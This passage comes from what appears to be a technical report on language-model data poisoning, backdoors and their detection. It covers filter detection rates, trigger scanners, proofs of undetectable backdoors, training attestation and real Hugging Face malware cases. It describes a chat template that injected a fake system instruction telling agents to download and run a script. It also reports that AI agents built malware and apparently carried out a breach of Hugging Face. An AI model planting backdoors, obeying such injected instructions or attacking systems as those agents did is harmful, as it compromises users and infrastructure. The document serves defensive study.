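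Graf and colleagues then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing comments that favoured one company. With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the largest model preferred that company in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Instruction tuning left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. It is unclear whether this trend continues in commercial models, which are much bigger. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, but Hubinger's team planted those backdoors after pretraining.

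### How screening works

Deduplication removes repeated text by comparing hashes to find exact copies and overlapping runs of words to find near copies. This stops an attacker who posts one text thousands of times, but not someone who varies the wording. In the HALFLIFE tests, deduplication did not change how much poison survived.

A quality classifier is a small model trained on examples of good and bad writing to score documents. The developer discards documents that score below a threshold. Because the classifier scores the whole page, a few lines of poison under a well-written article may barely change the score. Graf and colleagues suggest separating visitors' comments from the main text and filtering the comments more strictly, or comparing copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions.

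Anomaly detectors flag examples that differ from the rest. Some use perplexity, on the theory that a planted trigger makes a sentence hard to predict. Others turn each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and flag examples whose embeddings are far from their neighbours. These methods need no examples of poison, but they can also flag harmless text that is unusual, which is common on the web.

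A developer can also compare new data with a clean set, for example by looking for words that have suddenly become common. The pedestrian team used its golden dataset for this. The team's policy required a golden dataset to be 10% of the size of the full dataset. For 260 billion tokens, that would be 26 billion, which one person reading without a break would need about 150 years to verify, so in practice developers have to rely on sources they trust. None of these methods detects malicious code in the dataset files, which needs a separate check.

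### Measured detection rates

In 2026 several groups measured how well filters work on image–text collections and fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller than pretraining data. The results range from almost complete detection to none.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had the best results. It is based on the idea that a small group of poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, so they must have something in common, such as the same phrase beside unrelated pictures. TraceGuard measures six such features, ranks all the examples by each, and removes those near the top of several rankings.

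Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, had much less success with existing filters. They mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 genuine mathematics questions. The poison looked like ordinary mathematics but was meant to make the model repeat other contributors' questions, so it was a privacy attack and not a backdoor. Five of the ten filter set-ups they tried caught none of the poison.

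*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar failure for a perplexity filter on poisoned benchmark questions. The table compares the results. The shares of clean data for the two filters on mathematics questions are calculated from the precision and recall reported by Furukawa and Oprea.

| Filter | Data | Poison caught | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Image–text pairs, 19 attacks | 98.4% | 5.4% |
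| VDC, an earlier filter | The same | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CVDD, an anomaly detector, on answers only | Mathematics questions | 38.8% | About 1% |
| A language model as judge | The same | 4.1% | About 5% |
| Perplexity | Questions from the MMLU benchmark | 2.8% | At most 5% |

The perplexity filter failed because the poisoned questions were easier to predict than the clean ones. A second filter, which looks for examples that a partly trained model still gets wrong, had the same problem. Its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one) was 0.029 on one task and zero on two others, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The filter separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked the clean examples as more suspicious. A developer could reverse the filter to catch this attack, but only if they already knew about it.

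TraceGuard's results don't carry over to web text either. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison for one attack, the filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. The 250 documents were a share about 30,000 times smaller than 5%. TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10% of collections that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of them, so a removal doesn't prove there was an attack. An attacker who knew the method could evade it in some cases. Using two alternative wordings for the target phrase cut detection of one attack to 12.7%.

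High detection rates don't guarantee safety, because the remaining poison may be enough for the attack to succeed. In one of the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison, and the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all of it brought the rate down to 1.55%. If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents in the training data, a filter mainly raises the number they have to plant. A filter that catches 98.4% of them raises that number from 250 to about 15,600, while one that catches 38.8% raises it to only about 410.

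Some filters use signals from the model's training. *GradSentry* (2026) describes one that examines how each example would change the weights, and reports that it reliably removes backdoor examples from fine-tuning data. The filter has to compute that change separately for every example, and nobody has yet shown that it works for pretraining. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuning attack that survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

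### Searching the finished model for a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of what an audit has to find. A model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and has the model agree with the user. A working backdoor makes the model accept wrong suggestions nearly every time the phrase appears, while accuracy on questions without it stays at about 88%.

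One way to find a planted trigger is to try every possible one. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), this works for triggers of a single token. The search is impractical for longer triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers of three tokens, and trying a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. A phrase that makes a model misbehave may also be an ordinary jailbreak, which gets past the safety training of a clean model too, so the scanner needs a further measurement to distinguish jailbreaks from planted triggers.

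Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner narrows the search for triggers by using models' tendency to memorise their training data. It has the suspect model generate text freely, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with backdoors that produce insecure code. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary with the context.

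*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor was triggered by an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A scanner that depends on memorised phrases would probably have missed this backdoor.

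A backdoor is easier to detect when a prompt triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple detectors that used a model's internal activity and reached an AUROC above 0.99 on models with planted backdoors. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, but the researchers knew the trigger in advance. A developer who scans a model before release usually has no prompts containing the trigger to test it with.

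*SpecGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by monitoring the model in use. To save time, many systems use a small "draft" model to predict the large model's next words. SpecGuard raises an alarm when the large model rejects unusually many of these predictions. In the main tests, 0.0 to 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal, and most false alarms came from short answers. The method becomes unreliable if the draft model has the same backdoor. It also can't stop a release, and by the time it raises an alarm, the previous version may contain the backdoor too, so rolling back may not help.

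The timing of a scan also matters, because testing only the pretrained model can miss a backdoor that rarely works until after fine-tuning. In the 0.1% run of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the trigger worked on 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining and on 22.5% after the first round of fine-tuning. Perhaps the model couldn't carry out the task before fine-tuning.

### Can an attacker make a backdoor impossible to find?

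Scanners may keep improving, but they face some mathematical limits, which depend on what the attacker controls. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only add poisoned examples. Let V(x) = 1 if an input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker supplies examples that follow this rule, and training on them produces a model whose backdoor fires on the right inputs, with an error rate of at most ε. A defender with a similar set of examples can run the same training and predict V(x) for any new input by checking whether the backdoor fires, again with an error rate of at most ε. The defender can therefore reconstruct any trigger rule that poisoning can install, using no more examples than the attacker did.

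Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theory. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger rule succeeded together. Neither the defender nor the model could learn the rule when the trigger depended on a hard cryptographic problem.

This helps only if the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which might come from testers who try to break the model or from an investigation after an attack. The proof covers working out a trigger rule from those examples, not discovering that a model has a backdoor.

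*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers a more powerful attacker, who trains the whole model, as an outside contractor might. The paper proves two results. In the first, which applies to any model, the contractor adds a check for a digital signature. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the contractor wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who sends queries can't forge a signature, so they have practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the model without the backdoor. This result covers only testers who see just the model's answers. Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check.

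The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that transform the data using random numbers and then fit a model to the transformed data. The contractor uses the prescribed algorithm and data but chooses the "random" numbers dishonestly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

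Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time. The second also depends on the type of algorithm, and it doesn't show that a contractor could hide a backdoor in a large language model's weights in the same way. Neither proof applies to a stranger who plants documents on the web, because that attacker doesn't control the weights or the random numbers. Scanners remain useful against such attackers and against contractors who use cruder methods.

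A company that buys a model from a trainer it doesn't trust can't rely on a clean scan to rule out a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. It could insist on supplying the random numbers for training, but it would then need evidence that the trainer had used them.

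## Attesting the origin of training data

An attestation is a signed statement about data, a model or a process that another party can check. A company buying a model might want one for every step in the model's history. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs system that produces attestations while a training job runs. The system is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

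### Following a dataset through Atlas

The designers tried the system on two models. One is a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by how well they match a query. Each record in its training data contains a query, a text that matches it and one that doesn't. Suppose the bank orders a reranker for its help pages from a contractor, who rents computers from a cloud company.

Atlas hashes the dataset and every other file that enters or leaves the training job, then compares each hash with a log of the approved versions' hashes. If someone at the cloud provider edits a record before training starts, the dataset's hash won't match the one in the log.

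The training job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates so that even the machine's main operating system can't read or alter what is inside. Atlas uses Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). *PAL*M* (2026) points out that developers can therefore run their existing software in it. The processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the cloud company doesn't hold. The bank can compare this hash with the hash of the training program that it and the contractor agreed on.

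When the job finishes, Atlas writes a record containing the hashes of the inputs and the finished model, the settings, and the processor's report. It signs the record with a key from inside the TEE. The record also includes the hash of each input's earlier record. If a previous job removed duplicates from the dataset, the reranker's record contains the hash of that job's record, and so on back to the raw data. Nobody can change an old record without detection, because its hash would no longer match the one in the next record.

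The records go into a log that verifiers can read. The prototype uses a modified version of Rekor, the log of the Sigstore project. The log accepts only additions and stores the records as a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. Changing any record changes that final hash. A verifier needs about 20 hashes to confirm that a record is in a log of a million, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

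Before accepting the reranker, the bank's verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, then the reports from the protected hardware, and finally the chain of records, as far back as the bank's policy requires. The chain ends at the language model the reranker starts from, either Gemma-2B or MiniCPM-2B. Other developers trained these models without Atlas, so the bank gets a hash of the starting model but no record of what went into it.

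### What Atlas costs and whom the buyer must trust

The second model is BERT, an older language model that companies often fine-tune. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in both cases, mostly from writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these tests preliminary and give one upper limit for both models instead of separate figures. They also argue that Atlas would detect tampering, but they didn't test this by attacking it.

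Neither case closely resembles the training of a large language model, which developers spread over many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation). The reranker ran on ordinary Intel processors. Spoczynski and colleagues say that attesting GPUs remains difficult, and they leave training across several TEEs for future work.

Atlas is meant to protect the bank from a dishonest contractor, cloud company or file-sharing site. The bank still has to trust the people who run the log, check the records and manage the signing keys, and trust that Intel built the processor without exploitable flaws. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing. This is a serious gap, because the cloud company may be dishonest and its staff can open the machines. In the prototype, the verifier is part of the software that writes the records,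 so a cautious bank would run its own verifier on a separate computer.

### Four different claims

People often run together four claims about training data, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Mechanism | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A hash from an earlier date | Someone poisoned the file before that date |
| A named party vouches for the file | A digital signature | The signer was careless or dishonest, or a thief had the key |
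| The trainer used this file to make this model | A signed record from a TEE, or a proof of training | The file contained poison, or the trainer secretly added more data |
| The content is safe | None; screening and testing give partial evidence | The poison is of a kind that the filter misses |

The first three can all be true of a poisoned dataset, because checking a hash or signature does not detect poisoned text. An attacker who plants documents on the web wants the model to be trained faithfully on the dataset that contains them.

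Atlas could also attest a safety check. The contractor could run a poison filter inside the TEE and sign the result, so the bank would know that the dataset had passed that filter. But this evidence would be only as reliable as the filter, and some of the filters in the previous section caught no poison.

Attestation is more useful after someone has found poisoned data. With a chain of records, a developer can find and withdraw every model trained on the poisoned file, which is very hard to do from memory and old emails.

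### When web pages change after curation

Many large image datasets contain only links and captions, because copying the images would raise problems of storage, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on them has to download the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack that exploits this delay split-view poisoning, because the curator sees one image and the person who downloads it later sees another.

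The easiest way for an attacker to take control of images in a web-scraped dataset is to buy expired domains that hosted them. For $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. For $1,000, the share was at least 0.05%. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

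The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose to replace images whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image in the class they wanted in 60% of cases. When they wanted an image flagged as unsafe, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence of a real attack, as the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

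The curator can stop the swap by publishing the SHA-256 hash of each image, so that the downloading program can discard any image with a different hash. But websites also change images for ordinary reasons, such as resizing or converting them to another format. Carlini and colleagues tested the check on Conceptual Captions, whose original 3.3 million images they had kept since 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash. The check would discard 62% of the available images, and probably almost all of those are harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

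Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. LAION-5B had hashes of the links and captions but not of the images. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the curators of six datasets added image hashes, and the researchers gave the most popular download tool an option to check them.

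The curator also has to compute the hashes before an attack. If an attacker buys a domain and replaces an image before then, the poisoned image gets a valid hash, and the check will accept it and reject the original. A curator who adds hashes to an old dataset takes this risk with every link, unless they kept the original images.

Wikipedia snapshots are vulnerable to poisoning because they come out on a schedule. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the snapshot program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could make a bad edit just before that, and the snapshot would keep it even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. They estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though bans and limits on editing would lower the figure in practice. Hashing the finished snapshot would only preserve the bad edits. Waiting a day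 before publishing and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime would help more, since on their figures volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

### Proof-of-training-data

A buyer with a trustworthy dataset still needs to know that the trainer used it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to check this from records of the training run, without special hardware. The trainer gives a verifier the data and its order, the code, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The verifier then tests whether this history could have produced the final model.

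The verifier starts by recomputing the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. The trainer must derive it from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins the hashes, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed and order, so a trainer can't easily invent a second dataset that leads to the same model. A contractor who wanted to hide a backdoor in the "random" numbers, as in the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, could no longer choose them freely.

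Next, the verifier checks whether each checkpoint has learned from the data that came just before it. Choi and colleagues found that models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. They measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on document d

where the loss is the error of the model with weights W. Suppose the loss on held-out text is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on one document falls from 3.19 to 3.12 (invented figures). M rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which suggests that the trainer used the document between the two checkpoints. One document proves little, so the verifier samples 1% of the data from each segment.

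Finally, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and retrains suspicious segments, along with a few random ones. Hardware adds small random differences, so the retrained weights only have to be close to the reported ones.

The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 18 segments of training. The checks detected several kinds of forged history, including one that joined two different runs. They required 1.3% of the original computation, excluding retraining. Each retrained segment in this experiment would add another 5.6%.

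Secret additions are harder to detect because the verifier can't measure the loss on text they don't have. Choi and colleagues added unreported computer code amounting to 5% of one segment. The loss test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. The method does not reliably detect smaller additions confined to a few segments, and Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents from the previous section would make up less than 0.1% of one GPT-2 segment, about a sixtieth the size of the code addition.

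The trainer has to give the verifier all its data and weights, which few companies would do. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a scheme in which the verifier receives only hashes, and the checks run on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that can't communicate with the outside world.

### Newer methods and their costs

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update instead of occasional checkpoints. Their system multiplies the weights by fixed random matrices to get a short fingerprint, then stores its hash with hashes of the data and the optimiser's state (the running figures that training uses to adjust the weights). It also repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether they give the recorded result. A verifier can ask whether the training data included a particular text. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with the system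 took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The more updates an attacker has to falsify, the more likely the system is to detect the cheating. If the system repeats 1% of the updates and has no other way of detecting the secret data, a single dishonest update has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while 300 have only a 5% chance of all escaping. All 250 poisoned documents would fit into one batch in the GPT-2 experiment. But if a backdoor takes several training steps to learn, as Souly and colleagues suspect, the attacker would probably have to cheat more than once.

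The practical version of the system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, forge or change this program, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the computer and has good reason to try. Their formal proofs assume a cryptographically secure link instead, but the practical version uses the disguised program because it is faster.

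Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this assumption. They let a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data and receive answers with proofs. These proofs are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If proof time grew in proportion to model size, a model with 2 billion parameters would need up to 200 seconds per update, and 18,000 updates would take up to about six weeks.

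A proof takes less work if it covers less of the training process. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model is linked to an approved dataset without proving the whole training run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, but ties the proof to records of where the data came from, on the grounds that proving the training is "hollow" if nobody can trust the claims about the data.

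Protected hardware is probably more practical for large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the protected area can now include the GPUs and the encrypted links between them, which would fill one of the gaps in Atlas. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that ran models such as Llama 2 inside Intel's TEEs with less than 10% overhead. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the random numbers and the model's state inside a protected processor. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the processor repeats a random sample of them. The bank could check where the random numbers came from without trusting the GPU.

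### The NSA and CISA guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices. Four are to use reliable sources and record where data came from, check hashes, sign every revision, and process data on trusted infrastructure. The other six are to classify data and control access to it, encrypt it, store it on certified devices, use privacy-preserving techniques, delete it securely, and keep reassessing the risks.

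Some of the agencies' advice is specific enough to serve as a gate. Data should go into a signed, append-only database where possible, and staff should verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, they should abort the run and audit the database. To counter split-view poisoning, the agencies recommend that curators provide hashes, that downloaders check the data against them, and that curators regularly revisit the pages to see whether they have changed.

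They also suggest asking suppliers to certify formally that their data and models are free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a supplier who has never checked for compromised data could sign truthfully. A buyer would learn more by following another of their recommendations and asking how the supplier filtered the data, along with test results showing how well the filter works.

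For general web crawls, the agencies acknowledge that no original version exists to hash. They suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many sites, and advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data for now. They also recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. That advice now looks doubtful, because the 250-document experiment, released later that year, found that more clean data gave little protection.

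### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary gives copyright holders and researchers an idea of what kinds of material went into a model, but they can't use it to check that a particular file was used, or that nothing else was. An attestation, by contrast, can tie a model to an exact dataset while revealing only the dataset's hash.

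A company could therefore publish an accurate summary of its data without attesting anything, or attest the data without telling the public anything about its content. A buyer worried about poisoning would want the attestation and, if possible, access to the data, because even an accurate summary of billions of web pages would be far too general to reveal a few hundred poisoned ones.

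## Checking files uploaded to Hugging Face

A team that uses someone else's model can rarely negotiate attestations with the model's maker. The team usually downloads the model from a public site, and Hugging Face runs the largest one. Anyone with an account can upload a folder of files there, called a repository, and in November 2026 the site held about 3.27 million public model repositories. This gate checks the files before a program opens them, because opening some of them runs code the uploader wrote.

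### Why loading a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of the instructions can call functions. Rebuilding a model's weights takes only a few harmless functions, but an attacker can add a call that starts another program as soon as someone loads the model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) explains that model files from PyTorch, a popular training library, are essentially compressed pickles. Since early 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of functions during loading, though users can switch this restriction off.

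Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions, so loading a file doesn't run code as loading a pickle file can. The file begins with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and rejects a file with bytes that the header doesn't account for, so an attacker can't hide a program after the weights. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves or malicious code in the repository's other files.

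Some of those other files are Python scripts. If the standard software doesn't support a model's design, the uploader can supply loading code, and the model's configuration file names the script to use. Hugging Face's library runs such a script only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Many users do, because the model won't load without it.

A chat template is a less obvious risk. It turns a conversation into the exact text layout the model learned in training, and uploaders write it in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. Safetensors models keep the template in a separate file, while GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers, stores it in the model file. According to the software security company JFrog, the only publicly known case in which loading a GGUF file ran an attacker's code involved versions of the llama-cpp-python library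 older than 0.2.72. But a template that runs no code on the computer can still add hidden instructions to everything the user types.

The company Pillar Security points out that anyone who reads a template can see such instructions, but that people don't treat templates as code that matters for security. In January 2026, it counted over 180,000 compressed ("quantized") models on Hugging Face, about 88% of them in GGUF, and only around 2,600 with distinct templates. One person spending five minutes on each distinct template could read them all in about 27 working days.

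### How file scanners decide

Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, reads a pickle's instructions without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. A dangerous function that isn't on the list gets through. The scanner also has to interpret the file the same way as the program that loads it. Help Net Security describes two malicious models, found in early 2025, that seem to have been on the site for more than eight months. Their maker had used an unusual compression format and broken the instructions partway through. Picklescan gave an error at the break but did not report the dangerous call before it, which a loading program would already have run. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner. A stricter gate would reject any file the scanner can't read to the end.

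Antivirus programs such as ClamAV look for byte patterns from known malware. They detect old malware well but do poorly on anything new or compressed. ClamAV and a scanner from the security company Protect AI also found no problem with the two models, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*.

A third approach is to load the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does. The researcher halaali198 found a malicious model this way in May 2026 and, in *Malicious ML Model Report*, warned against relying only on scanners that never run the file. This approach can miss malware that checks whether it is on a test machine and does nothing there.

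Hugging Face can look very dangerous or fairly safe depending on how flagged models are counted. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. A suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious, however. Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports that JFrog found about 100 models with potentially harmful hidden behaviour in 2024 but judged only 10 to be truly malicious. Most of the others were demonstrations.

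Hugging Face's own 2024 scan of GGUF chat templates, listed by Ecosyste.ms, gives a clearer measure of false alarms. It flagged about 70 of more than 116,000 models, and one of those was dangerous. The false-alarm rate was about 0.06%, but nearly 99% of the alarms were false because dangerous models were so rare. The bank's poison filter mostly flagged genuine payments for the same reason.

Miss rates are harder to establish. All three scanners missed both 2025 models, but those models made the news because the scanners had missed them.

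### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The real repository is `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May the AI security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, a repository whose description was an almost exact copy of OpenAI's. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake's instructions differed from the original's by directing users to download the whole repository and run a script.

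The script first printed fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and on Windows that command led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts. None of this depended on how the weights were stored, so safetensors would have made no difference. The program wasn't in the repository, so a scanner could have found only the script, and the attacker could change what the script fetched without editing any files on Hugging Face.

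The theft program also looked for signs of a virtual machine or a debugging tool. The PowerShell command would have failed silently on Linux, which many test systems use. A tester could still have noticed a model-loading script contacting a text-sharing site and trying to start Windows PowerShell, which is a good reason to record the actions a program attempts as well as those it completes.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. A team that used downloads as a sign of safety would have trusted this model more than almost any other on the site.

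HiddenLayer then found six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April by another account, with the same web address and nearly the same script. A scanner with that address on its list would have caught the fake Privacy Filter, but the address could be listed only after someone had discovered the attack. By then, the six earlier repositories had been public for 13 days.

### The dataset that broke into Hugging Face

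In July an attacker targeted Hugging Face itself. Its servers open uploaded datasets to process them, so they face the same danger as a user who downloads a file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset abused two code-execution paths, one in a loader that accepted remote code and one in a template in the dataset's configuration. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

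A later technical timeline from Hugging Face corrects part of this account. The first path let the attacker read files but did not itself run code. It used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets that lets a file store some of its data in a separate file. The malicious dataset pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server, and the service read them and returned their contents. This gave the attacker passwords, access tokens and the source code of the processing program. The second path, a Jinja2 template, did run the attacker's code.

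The HDF Group's *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* stresses that HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code and that the feature worked as documented. A scanner looking for malicious code in the HDF5 file would have correctly found none. The missing check was one that rejects a stranger's file if it refers to anything outside itself. Keeping valuable secrets out of the process that opened strangers' files would also have helped.

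Hugging Face closed the code-execution paths and changed how it handles external references in HDF5 files. It found no evidence that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, and it checked its published software packages and found them clean.

### The models found in November

On 26 November 2026 a security researcher at malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises the findings. The scan read 572,184 chat templates without running them. Judging by the tool that malspark released, the scan also looked for data hidden after the weights in GGUF files. It found five malicious models from two accounts.

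That is about 1.5 per million repositories, or 9 per million templates. Neither figure is the share of malicious models on Hugging Face, because the scan covered templates and hidden data, not malicious pickles or loading scripts. Three of the five models were identical, so the scan found two distinct attacks.

In the first attack, an account called Mir2k uploaded two models with a Windows program attached after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally. One copy of the program was compressed, which hid the pattern an antivirus scanner would look for. The templates were clean at first. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed them so that the models began every reply with a command. If the user pasted it into PowerShell, the command would extract and start the program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and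 use the webcam.

Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag these files. Loading the models in isolation would probably have revealed nothing either, because the attack needed a person to copy the command. A template check would have passed both models until 26 November, so a result from the day of upload is weak evidence about later versions. A user who recorded the file's hash and kept the old version would have had the hidden program on their computer, but not the command that started it.

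The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This attack required only an agent with permission to use the terminal, without a hidden program or any copying by the user.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, puts the total at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them on 29 November. Download counts overstate infections, because many people downloaded the Mir2k models before the template changed, and others presumably never ran the command. 黃 also cites a Spectrum Security analysis warning that safetensors would prevent the hidden data but not a malicious template in a separate file.

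Two other cases from the same month involved threats that a scan of templates does not cover. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a JFrog investigation of a fake Llama model whose configuration pointed to a password-stealing script. An AI agent had made it, tested it on its own machine and sent its own keys to a public page. Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

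JFrog also found 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that advertised cheats for computer games, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The pages led visitors through GitHub to another website that hosted the malware. Hugging Face could scan every file it stores and still miss the malware, because the harmful part of these pages was a link.

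### How model signing works

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. It can use an ordinary private key, or Sigstore, which saves the publisher from having to protect a key for years. With Sigstore, signing works as follows:

1. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The list covers configuration files, scripts and templates as well as weights, unless the publisher excludes some.
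2. The publisher logs in, for example with a work email address. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new public key for about ten minutes.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key and then discards that key.
4. Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, the public log that Atlas also adapted, which shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
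5. The publisher uploads the signature and certificate with the model.
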